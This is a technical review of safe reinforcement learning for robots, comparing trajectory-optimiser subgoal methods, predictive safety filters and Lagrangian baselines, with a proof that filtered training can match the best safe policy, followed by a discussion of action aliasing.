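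Yang and colleagues applied the idea to the Safety Gym benchmark in 2023. They argue that having the optimiser enforce the constraints also makes the policy's training more stable.

### A decision problem without a cost term

In Yang and colleagues' main task, a robot pushes a box to a goal while staying out of circular hazard zones. Each step in a zone adds 1 to the cost. The robot earns reward for moving closer to the box and for moving the box closer to the goal. Yang and colleagues turn this CMDP into what they call a safety-embedded Markov decision process, which has no cost limit.

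The states stay the same, but the actions change. The paper's abstract describes a policy that outputs a sequence of actions, which the optimiser then makes safe. In the experiments, however, the policy outputs a single point $a'$, the subgoal, at most 2 m from the robot along each axis. The optimiser plans a path towards it, and a further controller moves the robot along that path for $k$ steps. The learning algorithm then stores one transition, which consists of the old state, the subgoal, the new state and the sum of the rewards along the way:

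$$r'_t = r_{t,1} + r_{t,2} + \dots + r_{t,k}.$$

The optimiser replans every ten steps, so the policy makes 100 decisions in an episode of 1,000 steps. This can make a long task easier to learn, even when there is nothing to avoid. Yang's master's thesis, *Exploring Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), gives a fuller account of the method and keeps the discount factor unchanged. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.90 of its value if those steps involve ten decisions, compared with 0.37 if the policy decides at every step.

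The cost limit becomes unnecessary if the optimiser always finds a path that avoids the hazards and the robot follows it exactly. Every step then has a cost of 0, whichever subgoal the policy picks. The expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ is therefore 0 for every policy $\pi$, so every policy satisfies a limit of 0. The problem is then only to maximise the return, which a standard algorithm such as SAC can do.

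The argument for stability is that, with the optimiser in place, the reward stays fixed and the algorithm has no cost to estimate. A Lagrangian method instead trains on the reward $r - \lambda c$, which changes whenever the multiplier $\lambda$ changes, so the critic has to keep revising its estimates. Yang and colleagues add that underestimating the cost leads to an unsafe policy and overestimating it leads to an overcautious one.

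The drawback is that if the two conditions fail and the robot enters a hazard, nothing in the reward discourages the subgoal that led there. The policy may even learn to choose such subgoals when they offer a shorter way to the goal.

### Planning and following the path

The optimiser represents a path as 30 waypoints $x_1, \dots, x_N$, each with a velocity $v_i$. If the robot is at $p$ and the obstacles are at $o_1, o_2, \dots$, it solves

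$$\min_{X,V} \|x_N - a'\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_1 - p\|^2 \le \delta_{\text{init}}, \quad h_{\text{smooth}}(X,V) \le \delta_{\text{smooth}}, \quad \sum_{i,j} h_{\text{coll}}(x_i,o_j) \le 0.$$

The objective pulls the last waypoint towards the subgoal. Reaching the subgoal is not a constraint, so if the policy picks a point inside a hazard, the path can stop short of it. The start constraint ties the first waypoint to the robot's position. The smoothness term, shown here without its weights, penalises jumps in position and sudden changes of velocity:

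$$h_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \|x_{i+1} - x_i - v_i \Delta t\|^2 + \|v_{i+1} - v_i\|^2.$$

The collision term is zero for any waypoint at least $\epsilon'$ from an obstacle's centre and grows with the square of the intrusion:

$$h_{\text{coll}}(x_i,o_j) = \max\big(0,\ \epsilon' - \|x_i - o_j\|\big)^2.$$

In training, $\epsilon'$ was 0.5 m, at least as large as the distance at which the benchmark counts a violation. Any extra margin absorbs sensor noise and tracking errors.

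The solver adds the three constraints to the objective with a single Lagrange multiplier. At test time, it raises the multiplier until no waypoint is too close to an obstacle. Unlike the multiplier in a CMDP, this one responds to violations in a plan, before the robot has moved.

A simplified case with only the last waypoint shows what the multiplier does. Suppose the subgoal lies 0.2 m inside the margin around a hazard, and the path ends $y$ metres inside it. The solver minimises $(0.2 - y)^2 + \lambda y^2$, which gives

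$$y = \frac{0.2}{1+\lambda}.$$

The path ends 10 cm inside the margin for $\lambda = 1$, 2 cm for $\lambda = 9$ and 2 mm for $\lambda = 99$. With a fixed multiplier, the constraint is a penalty, so a subgoal deeper inside the margin pulls the path further in.

A separate controller then follows the waypoints. For most of the robots, this is a second SAC policy trained for a million steps in an arena without obstacles to drive to nearby points. At each step it heads for the next waypoint at least 0.2 m away.

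The optimiser plans only the robot's own path and has no model of how the box moves. The policy has to learn where to place subgoals so that the robot gets behind the box and pushes it the right way. This division suits tasks that involve contact, because planning through the physics of pushing is slow and difficult over long distances.

The plan also lacks the dynamics model and terminal safe set of a predictive safety filter. Instead of a terminal set, Yang relies on the robot being able to stay still. A robot at rest outside every margin can remain there, so a path with all 30 waypoints at its current position satisfies every constraint. The solver starts from this path and can return it if it finds nothing better.

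Yang acknowledges a gap in this argument. The constraints fix the robot's starting position but not its starting velocity, and the robot is already moving at most replans. For example, a cart moving at 2 m/s one metre from a wall needs two metres to stop if it can brake at only 1 m/s², yet "stay here" satisfies the constraints. Yang suggests that the follower could bring the robot to rest at the end of each stretch.

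### Results with no violations allowed

Yang and colleagues tested the method on six box-pushing tasks with four simulated robots. Point has one actuator for turning and one for driving, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Ant has four legs with eight joints. Mass, which Yang and colleagues added, can move in any direction on command and needs no learned follower. Tasks whose names end in 2 have more obstacles.

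They compared it with five methods that learn to satisfy constraints from cost signals, training each method with four seeds. They set the cost limit to 0 for evaluation instead of the usual 25. Their method used ten million steps in total, including the million for the follower. CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO had 60 million steps on every task except Ant, where they had ten million. The other two methods, Safety Editor and CVPO, had ten million on every task.

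The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot delivered the box and the average number of violating steps per episode. CPO was the only competing method that learned to push the box with any regularity.

| Task | Yang and colleagues: success | Violating steps | CPO: success | Violating steps | Highest success among the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassPush1 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 28.00 | 0.05 |
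| PointPush1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 5.04 | 0.08 |
| CarPush1 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 14.44 | 0.11 |
| AntPush1 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 9.35 | 0.00 |
| PointPush2 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 27.40 | 0.03 |
| CarPush2 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 41.58 | 0.01 |

On PointPush1 and CarPush1, CPO delivered the box almost as often as the subgoal method, but only by driving through hazards. In a variant where a new goal appeared after each delivery, CPO earned slightly more reward on PointPush1 (5.47 against 5.29), but it had 16 violating steps per episode while the subgoal method had none.

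The Ant result is harder to interpret because the follower had already learned to walk, using a reward designed for walking, before the policy began to learn the box-pushing task. The competing methods had to learn walking, pushing and avoidance together from the reward for pushing.

Yang and colleagues also transferred a simulation-trained policy to a real Franka arm without further training. The arm used its fingertip to push a box around marked hazards on a plane. In ten layouts, it succeeded eight times within the 60 steps allowed, and the other attempts timed out or got stuck near an obstacle. A policy trained with the Lagrangian version of TRPO succeeded in none of the ten. Neither policy entered a hazard, so they differed in task success but not in safety. The TRPO policy had also rarely succeeded in simulation. CPO, which pushed the box far more often in simulation, was not tested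 on the arm.

### The evidence for steadier training

The stability claim rests mainly on training curves, where the new method's reward climbs well above its competitors' while the cost stays low. Each curve averages four seeds, with a band showing the standard error. With four runs, the standard error is half the standard deviation, so the band understates how much individual runs differ. Yang also smoothed the curves, which hides much of the jitter within a run. Neither the thesis nor the later paper reports any of the measures of training stability that Chan and colleagues propose, such as the worst drops in performance and the poorest runs.

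The comparison is also a problem. Yang and colleagues attribute the low rewards of the Lagrangian methods to unstable training, but stable training can produce low rewards too, for example when a robot learns to stand still and never moves again.

A limit of exactly 0 also means that the multiplier can rise but never fall, because it falls only when the cost is below the limit, and the cost cannot be negative. Every accident early in training therefore permanently increases the penalty, and the safest response is often to stop moving. With the customary limit of 25, the multiplier could fall again once the cost dropped below 25. Yang and colleagues did not run a comparison at that limit, which would have shown how much of the difference comes from the strict setting.

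The pushing task may also be hard for reasons unrelated to safety. In another chapter of the thesis, Yang trained the Lagrangian version of PPO with a cost limit that starts loose and tightens in stages. Most tasks benefited, but PointPush2 did not improve significantly, and Yang suspects that high returns are hard to achieve on that task even without a cost limit. If so, the standard methods did badly there partly because they could not learn to push the box.

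Other researchers have since come close to zero cost without a trajectory optimiser. *SafeDreamer* (2023) learns a model of the environment from camera images and uses it to plan or to train the policy. It attributes the poor results of Lagrangian methods at low cost limits to errors in the critic's estimates. On SafetyPointPush1, a version of the pushing task in a successor to Safety Gym, *SafeDreamer* reached nearly zero cost and matched the reward of an algorithm that ignored safety. The observations differ too much to compare scores directly, but the result shows that a method can learn constraints from cost and still perform well under a strict limit.

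The experiments show that, under a strict limit, the policy learns more and violates constraints less than five alternatives do. They are much weaker evidence that its training is more reliable across seeds.

### Subgoals or safety?

The method has the policy choose subgoals instead of motor commands, and it also keeps the robot away from hazards. Either change could explain the faster learning. The cleanest test would keep the optimiser and remove only its collision constraint. If the policy still learned as quickly, the subgoals would be the explanation. None of the reported experiments does this, although several come close.

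To test whether an optimiser is necessary, Yang and colleagues replaced it with a low-level policy trained with the Lagrangian version of PPO to reach points safely. The high-level policy still chose subgoals and learned with SAC. The low-level policy never stopped violating the safety constraints during its own training. With this policy, the complete system committed 40.25 violations per episode with Mass, 24.16 with Point and 6.75 with Car, while the system with the optimiser committed none.

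In that experiment, the unsafe system earned a reward of 14.62 with Mass, more than three times the safe system's 4.31, so a subgoal policy could learn to push the box without effective protection from hazards. With Point and Car, the unsafe system earned almost nothing (−0.87 and 0.18), but these robots are harder to steer, and the low-level policy had to learn steering and avoidance together.

In another variant, Yang and colleagues kept the learned follower and used the Lagrangian version of PPO to choose the subgoals. Its rewards were 0.16 with Point and 0.15 with Car, far below the full method's 5.69 and 4.57. The missing optimiser could explain the gap, but so could the switch from SAC to PPO at the upper level.

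Yang and colleagues also tested a method without subgoals, combining SAC with the one-step safety layer of Dalal and colleagues on PointPush1. This combination earned less reward and violated more constraints than their own method. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the learned cost model, which was still not accurate enough after a million random steps. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a reliable safety layer could do for a policy that outputs motor commands.

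*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Low-Level MPC for Multi-Agent Control* (Studt and Schildbach, 2025) separates the two effects better. It compares three kinds of policy, trained in a simulation where two predators hunt three faster prey in a circular arena. The first outputs accelerations directly. The second also outputs accelerations, but a model predictive controller corrects them to prevent collisions, much like a predictive safety filter. The third picks a prey and a target point within 10 m of it, and a model predictive controller steers the predator there.

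In an arena without obstacles, the corrected and uncorrected acceleration policies learned at a similar pace and took 96 and 98 steps on average to catch all the prey, while the subgoal policy took 65. Collision avoidance made little difference, so the improvement came mostly from the subgoals.

In the hardest arena, which had obstacles and ended the episode after any collision, policies learned the task only with a safety layer. The uncorrected policy caught all the prey in 0.8 per cent of episodes and had 986 collisions per 1,000 episodes. The corrected policy caught them all in 96.6 per cent of episodes and the subgoal policy in 99.4 per cent, and each had six collisions per 1,000 episodes. The subgoal policy finished the hunt in 75 steps, about half the 145 that the corrected policy needed.

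Averaged over three arenas, the subgoal policy reached 80 per cent of its final reward after 2.3 million steps, the corrected policy after 4.0 million and the uncorrected policy after 7.1 million. These figures appear to measure each policy against its own final level, so the uncorrected policy's figure partly reflects how soon it settled at a poor result. The subgoal policy also began with an advantage. Every target lies near a prey, so even an untrained policy sends the predators in roughly the right direction. Studt and Schildbach describe this as prior knowledge they built in deliberately. Yang and colleagues gave their policy no such prior knowledge, since its subgoals can lie anywhere around the robot.

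*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) provides further evidence that subgoals help even without a safety component. Its method, ITES, has no trajectory optimiser. The upper policy learns to prefer subgoals that a neural network rates as safe, and the lower policy checks its movements in a learned model of the environment. In a C-shaped maze with a four-legged robot, ITES reached the goal in 88 per cent of episodes. The best single-level policy reached it in 38 per cent, using a training curriculum that generated intermediate subgoals after failures, and the best method without any subgoals reached it in 20 per cent. Several of the other methods had a low safety cost mainly because the robot hardly moved. A subgoal method with no safety component succeeded about as often as ITES, so the high success rate in this maze came from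 the subgoals.

Replacing the optimiser with a learned low-level policy failed in the earlier experiment, but ITES shows that a different learned design can keep violations within a set limit. In the C-shaped maze, ITES averaged 15 violations against a limit of 25. In a harder maze, it averaged 183 against a limit of 200 but succeeded in only 35 per cent of episodes. Gorbov and colleagues found that safety was needed at both levels, because a robot can violate constraints on its way to a safe subgoal. A trajectory optimiser addresses this directly because it checks the path as well as the subgoal.

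### Violations and planning time

The optimiser did not prevent all violations, and most occurred during training. To save computing time and encourage exploration, Yang and colleagues kept the multiplier fixed while the policy learned. They raised it to its maximum only when the robot was already too close to an obstacle. Some training paths therefore crossed hazards, as one would expect from the formula for $y$. Training this way on a real machine would require adjusting the multiplier from the beginning, and none of the experiments tests how that would affect learning.

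The thesis measures the effect of the fixed multiplier on the finished policies.

| Robot | Reward, adjusted multiplier | Violating steps | Reward, fixed multiplier | Violating steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4.31 | 0.00 | 8.61 | 0.23 |
| Point | 5.69 | 0.00 | 5.74 | 0.14 |
| Car | 4.57 | 0.00 | 5.66 | 0.02 |

The fixed multiplier caused few violations, but it doubled Mass's reward because the robot sometimes cut through a hazard to shorten its path. Sensor noise was another reason for Mass's low score. When the optimiser received the exact obstacle positions, its reward rose from 4.31 to 10.00 with no violations. Point and Car gained only 0.01 and 0.76.

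The safety claims became more modest as the tests grew harder. The thesis describes the optimiser's paths as guaranteed to be safe if the robot starts at rest in a safe position, and it reports no violations by the finished policies. It covers Mass, Point and Car on the easier tasks. The paper, which Yang and colleagues presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024, adds Ant and the tasks with more obstacles. Violations occurred in two of those three additional tasks, and the abstract describes violations as "near-zero".

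Yang and colleagues list several possible causes: errors in estimating the position of the robot or obstacles, imperfect tracking of the path, hazards between two waypoints, and states from which no safe path exists. The method also assumes that obstacles do not move, that the robot can tell which objects are dangerous, and that the designer can state the safety rule in advance. Methods that learn from cost signals do not need a rule stated in advance. Yang and colleagues consider this requirement a mild restriction for obstacle avoidance, where the rule is usually obvious.

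Planning is also slow, with each replan taking 0.76 seconds on average. Spread over the ten steps between replans, the whole system needed 0.083 seconds per step, about 490 times as long as CPO or the Lagrangian methods, which only evaluate a small neural network. A simulator can pause while the solver works, but a real robot has to wait or keep following the old path for most of a second. That delay is acceptable if nothing else is moving, but not if people or vehicles are moving nearby.

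### Telling the policy when planning fails

*OASIS* (Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues, 2026) uses a much faster optimiser and moving obstacles. As in Yang and colleagues' work, a SAC policy picks subgoals, here up to 1.35 m away. A model predictive controller then plans 1.5 seconds ahead using a model of the robot's dynamics. At every control step, it approximates the full problem as one quadratic program and solves it in about 36 milliseconds. This is fast enough for continuous driving, because the robot needs a new command every 100 milliseconds.

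OASIS also addresses a weakness of the basic arrangement. The solver may find no acceptable plan for a subgoal that looks sensible. The robot then brakes, and the policy gets only indirect evidence of the cause, from the next state and a low reward. OASIS therefore adds a number to the policy's next observation: 1 if every plan since the last subgoal succeeded, 0 if any failed, and −1 if there has been no planning yet. The reward also includes a small penalty for failed plans and emergency stops.

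With both the extra number and the penalty, the robot reached its goal in 77.4 per cent of 500 simulated test runs. With the penalty alone it succeeded in 70.6 per cent, and with neither in 72.8 per cent. The penalty for solver failures therefore helped only if the policy could also observe them. The same controller without a learned policy, steering straight for the final goal, succeeded in 68.4 per cent of runs. It never failed in a course with only stationary obstacles, so learned subgoals could not raise its success rate there.

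Hajizadeh and colleagues trained the full method with three seeds, which reached final success rates of 75.8, 77.4 and 76.2 per cent. This narrow range is consistent with stable training, but three runs are few. A hand-written subgoal rule also helped the policy by supplying demonstrations at the start and occasional actions throughout training. The study did not include a policy without an optimiser for comparison, so it is unknown how much the optimiser contributed to the consistency.

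Safety was much worse than in the static tasks of Yang and colleagues. The robot hit an obstacle or left the permitted area in 19.2 per cent of test runs. In the most crowded setting, with four fixed and seven moving obstacles, it reached the goal only 56 per cent of the time. The controller treats each obstacle's velocity as constant, but the simulated obstacles can change speed and direction. Most of its barrier conditions, which limit how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle, are soft constraints so that the solver fails less often. Removing the barrier conditions and keeping only a minimum distance to the predicted obstacle positions cut computing time to about 5 milliseconds but raised the collision rate to 30.8 per cent.

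## Whether the safety layer lowers the best performance that can be learned

A safety layer rules out some actions, so it might limit how well a policy can perform, however long it trains. Gros and colleagues showed in 2020 that a layer can lower performance more than the safety rules require if the policy learns without taking the layer into account. Suppose a cart may safely accelerate at up to 1/3 m/s², and the reward is 10 for accelerating at 1 m/s², 4 for 1/3 m/s² and 6 for 0 m/s². The policy proposes 1 m/s², the layer executes the closest safe action, 1/3 m/s², and the cart receives 4, when it could safely have received 6 by not accelerating. For Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest estimated value, Gros and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the safe action with the highest estimated value instead of the safe action closest to the policy's proposal.

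A policy trained with the layer on can also learn to solve this problem. Proposing +1 earns it 4 and proposing 0 earns it 6, so it learns to propose 0. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac prove that a policy trained under an ideal filter can match the best policy that never breaks a constraint.

### The filter as part of the environment

The theorem applies when no safety violations are allowed. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which safety can be maintained. For the cart, this set contains every combination of position and speed from which full braking stops the cart in time. An action is safe in state $s$ if every state it could lead to lies in $\Omega^*$, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of these actions.

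A perfect filter $\phi$ turns a proposed action $a$ into an executed action $\phi(s,a)$ and satisfies two conditions:

$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ whenever } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

An ideal safety filter replaces every unsafe action the policy proposes with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. The replacement doesn't have to be the closest safe action. A permissive filter, which leaves as many safe actions as possible unchanged, approximates this ideal.

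The filtered decision process treats the filter as part of the environment. Its states are those in $\Omega^*$, and the policy may propose any action. Rewards and next states depend on the executed action:

$$r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a)).$$

The policy therefore faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem without constraints.

### The theorem and its proof

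The theorem makes three claims, about safety during training, convergence and final performance.

Training is safe whatever the policy proposes. Every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, and the filter executes only actions that keep the robot there.

An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems also converges on the filtered one. Convergence proofs typically assume bounded rewards and fixed dynamics. If the original problem has both and the filter is fixed, the filtered problem has both too, so the same proof applies.

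A policy that is optimal in the filtered process is also as good as the best safe policy, provided the robot runs it with the same filter. To prove this, Oh and colleagues compare the equations for the best achievable return $V^*$. In the filtered process,

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big] \Big\},$$

and for policies restricted to safe actions,

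$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s') \mid s,a\big] \Big\}.$$

The filter replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so the executed actions $\phi(s,a)$, taken over all proposals $a$, are exactly the safe actions. Maximising over proposals therefore gives the same value as maximising over safe actions. Because $\gamma$ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the Bellman equation has only one bounded solution, so the best return is the same in both cases.

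The result also covers imperfect policies. If a policy's return is within 5 of the best possible in the filtered process, the robot's return is within 5 of the best safe policy's.

The comparison is always with the best *safe* policy, because a robot allowed to cut through hazards can earn more reward, as the Mass robot did when Yang and colleagues relaxed their optimiser.

### How realistic the premises are

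A perfect filter is usually impossible to compute. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set*, a 2023 paper, calls the largest safe set very difficult to obtain in general. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard numerical method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, while the simulated car in their experiments has 40 or 72 observed quantities.

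Under the definition, an action is also safe only if it is certain to avoid failure. If the model includes unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise in the robot's position, every action has some chance of ending in failure, so no action is safe and $\Omega^*$ is empty. The theorem therefore suits systems whose disturbances have a known bound.

Starting each episode in a safe state is usually easier to arrange. Oh et al. placed their car well away from obstacles. But if an unexpectedly strong push takes a robot out of $\Omega^*$, no policy can guarantee its safety, and the theorem no longer applies.

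The requirement that the filter stay fixed excludes many recent designs. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses a predictive filter whose model is a group of neural networks. The filter permits only plans in regions where the networks' predictions largely agree, and these regions grow as data accumulate. *FAITH* (2026) trains its filter alongside the task policy, although its equivalence result assumes a fixed, perfect filter. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating its filter from new data and reports that this creates trade-offs between safety and exploration. The theorem could still apply once such a filter stops changing, but it does not cover the period before that.

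Even a predictive filter with a fixed model can violate this premise. When its solver fails, the filter may follow the plan stored from the previous step. The executed action then depends on that plan as well as on the current state and proposal, so the same proposal in the same state can have different results. The argument would hold if the state included the stored plan, but the policy does not normally observe that plan.

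The remaining premise is that the learning algorithm converges on ordinary problems. Proofs exist for simple cases, such as Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action. They require the algorithm to keep trying all the relevant actions, which Oh and colleagues assume it still does under the filter. There is usually no such proof for policies based on large neural networks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) points out that algorithms rarely find optimal policies when states and actions are continuous, as they are for most robots.

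### What an overcautious filter costs

A filter that blocks safe actions can permanently lower the best achievable return. In the earlier example of the cart and the wall, a filter with four planned inputs allowed every safe acceleration, but one with two allowed only full braking. With the two-input filter, the cart brakes fully in that state under every policy, so training cannot change its behaviour there.

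The loss can be large over a whole task. Suppose the cart must travel 100 m from rest to rest as quickly as possible, again with acceleration between −1 and +1 m/s². As before, a filter with $N$ planned inputs limits the speed to $N-1$ m/s.

| Planned inputs | Top speed | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 m/s | 101 s |
| 4 | 3 m/s | 37 s |
| 11 or more | 10 m/s | 20 s |

The cart cannot get there in less than 101 seconds under the two-input filter, however long the policy is trained. Four planned inputs were enough near the wall but are far too few here. But a cart that only has to travel at 1 m/s loses no performance under any of these filters. An overcautious filter lowers the best return only if the best safe policy needs actions that the filter blocks.

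Margins for model error have a similar effect. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) compares safe sets for one linear system with ten planned steps. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter does not certify some states that another method certifies as safe.

Markgraf and colleagues prove a related result that does not require the largest safe set. They show that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or as the last stage of the policy. This holds even for an overcautious filter, because it imposes the same unnecessary restrictions in both cases. The result therefore cannot show that filtering does not lower the best achievable return.

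### Reaching the best performance

The theorem of Oh and colleagues describes the policy that training approaches in the limit, but not how many steps that takes. A filter could therefore leave the best return unchanged and still make learning ten times slower or faster.

In ordinary model predictive shielding, the fixed backup takes no account of the task, so a robot that could steer around an obstacle may stop in front of it instead. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting loss recovery regret. This is the difference in return between acting optimally throughout and executing the backup once before acting optimally, averaged over the states where the backup takes over.

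Their own version replaces the backup with a planner. When the shield rejects a proposal, the planner looks for a safe sequence of actions that maximises the reward over the next $n$ steps plus the critic's estimate of the reward after that. The policy also learns from the planner's actions. In theory, the regret is at most proportional to $\gamma^n$ if the planner searches thoroughly enough. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the five steps used in the experiments, this factor is 0.95, so the bound explains little of the improvement they observed.

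That improvement was large on the hardest task, in which a simulated robot has to pass through openings in two rotating circular walls. With a robot that could accelerate in any direction, the planner version reached an average return of 13.0 over five seeds, compared with −0.9 for ordinary shielding. With a two-wheeled robot, the figures were 13.0 and 8.5. With only one wall, the two methods performed about equally well.

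Both versions use the same test to accept or reject proposals, and the planner chooses only actions that would pass it. A policy under ordinary shielding could therefore have proposed the same actions and earned the same return, but it did not learn to do so. Early in training, the backup kept pushing the robot back out of the first opening, so the policy gained little experience of what lay beyond. The choice of replacement action does not affect the theorem, but here it determined whether the policy learned the task.

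### Experiments with filters in the loop

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on the two-wheeled Car robot in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it follows a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. They trained a SAC policy with each of two filters and compared these with CPO and with plain SAC, where an episode ended after a violation. They ran each method with five seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

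Both filters relied on a fallback policy and a safety measure that Oh and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning, rather than on a trajectory optimiser. The value-based filter accepts a proposal if the learned measure rates it as safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposal followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts it if the car nearly stops without a violation.

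The rollout-based filter allowed no violations while the task policy trained. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than with plain SAC or CPO. In the Goal task, both filtered policies performed about as well as plain SAC. CPO was far behind at 100,000 steps and caught up only with much longer training. In the Circle task, the policy with the rollout-based filter received more reward than all the others, including CPO after convergence.

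An unfiltered car can execute any action that a filtered car can, so the filter cannot have raised the best possible return in the Circle task. Plain SAC must have stopped short of its best performance. The rollout-based filter also made learning faster in this task, where driving fast often leads to the wall. The effect was weaker in the Goal task, where the direct route is often free of obstacles. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work.

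These experiments show that an approximate filter can be good enough on two fairly simple tasks, but they do not test the theorem directly because neither filter was perfect. The value-based filter accepted some unsafe actions, and the rollout-based filter can reject a safe action if its particular fallback policy cannot recover afterwards.

The zero-violation result also covers only task training, not the training needed to build the filter. The filter's safety policy trained for two million steps, at least 13 times as long as the task policies. The rollout-based filter needs an accurate simulator to check each action. An engineer can reuse the filter for other tasks, but only if the robot's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

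Frauenknecht and colleagues tested a filter that does optimise trajectories. They used a simulated pendulum, a cart-and-pole system and a drone with 12 state variables, with eight seeds. Final returns were about the same as those of plain SAC and of the unfiltered version of the same model-based algorithm. The filter led to fewer violations than an earlier filter based on neural networks. However, they simplified it in ways that removed its formal guarantee, so this too is a test of an approximate filter.

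### Learning to cooperate with a filter in competition

Competition adds a difficulty because an opponent that is also learning changes the consequences of each action. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to games between two robots in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each player has a perfect filter that keeps it safe whatever the opponent does. An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching. Wu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players may use only safe policies. If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game, the same switch would bring the same gain in the filtered game, because the filter leaves that policy's actions unchanged.

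They tested the idea in a simulated game in which two four-legged robots try to reach each other's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The filter, again learned in advance, searches near the proposed action for one that a safety critic accepts. If it finds none, it uses a fallback policy. It checks single actions and does not optimise trajectories.

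The comparison included four methods that learn the task and safety together. Wu and colleagues tested each as trained, and again with the same filter added only after training. The table gives the percentages of games won and of games without a violation. In the attack–defence version, one robot tries to reach a line before time runs out and the other tries to stop it.

| Training method | Filter | Symmetric: wins | No violation | Attack–defence: wins | No violation |
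|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Training and play | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Episode ends at violation | None | 56.0 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| | Play only | 51.3 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 69.1 |
| Fixed penalty | None | 52.8 | 75.9 | 51.4 | 68.9 |
| | Play only | 53.5 | 89.2 | 41.6 | 76.6 |
| Lagrangian PPO | None | 37.2 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| | Play only | 44.6 | 91.5 | 49.5 | 75.7 |
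| CPO | None | 37.6 | 65.3 | 22.3 | 46.9 |
| | Play only | 40.5 | 84.3 | 30.6 | 71.4 |

Adding the filter after training usually made the robots safer but did little to raise their win rates in the symmetric game. In the attack–defence game, it lowered the win rates of three of the four methods by 10 to 22 percentage points. The policies had never trained with the filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions, which the filter interrupted. Gros and colleagues had described the same problem for projection. Policies that trained with the filter learned tactics that needed fewer corrections, including feints and sudden turns.

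Results also varied less between seeds when policies were trained with the filter. In the symmetric game, the standard deviation of the win rate over five seeds was 2.0 points with the filter and between 6.3 and 11.4 points for the unfiltered methods. This is more direct evidence of training stability than in most studies of safety layers, although it covers only the selected policies and not how training progressed.

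Even with the filter, violations occurred in about a tenth of the games. The theorem gives no guarantee against reckless opponents, and the tournament included some. The most successful opponent won 11 per cent more of the games than it lost against the filter-trained policies, compared with 54 to 75 per cent for the other methods. An opponent trained specifically to beat the filter-trained policies might do better.

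Wu and colleagues also had a real robot play against a person, with ten rounds in each role. The filter-trained robot scored in seven rounds as attacker and held out in seven as defender. The best alternative, trained with episodes that ended at a violation, scored in five and held out in six. Ten rounds per role are too few to separate the two methods reliably.

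## When different proposals lead to the same executed action

A safety layer can leave the best achievable return unchanged and still make it hard to find a policy that achieves it, because different proposals can earn the same reward. When the cart approaching the wall is at 5 m and moving at 2 m/s, a filter with four planned inputs permits accelerations up to 1/3 m/s², so the cart accelerates at 1/3 m/s² whether the policy proposes 0.4 or 1 m/s². Every proposal from 1/3 to 1 m/s², a third of the available range, takes the cart to 7.17 m at 2.33 m/s and earns the same reward.

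Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. It is a problem for algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. Suppose the policy proposes 0.8, but not accelerating would earn more reward. Lowering the proposal to 0.75 doesn't change the executed action or the reward, so the algorithm gets no signal to lower it further. Only a proposal below 1/3 would make a difference.

If the cart accelerates at 1/3, then one second later only full braking can stop it in time, so the filter turns every proposal into −1. The learner loses nothing from this complete aliasing because no other action is safe in that state. Aliasing does harm when a better safe action exists but the policy's proposals lie in a region where the return is constant.

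### Which differences disappear

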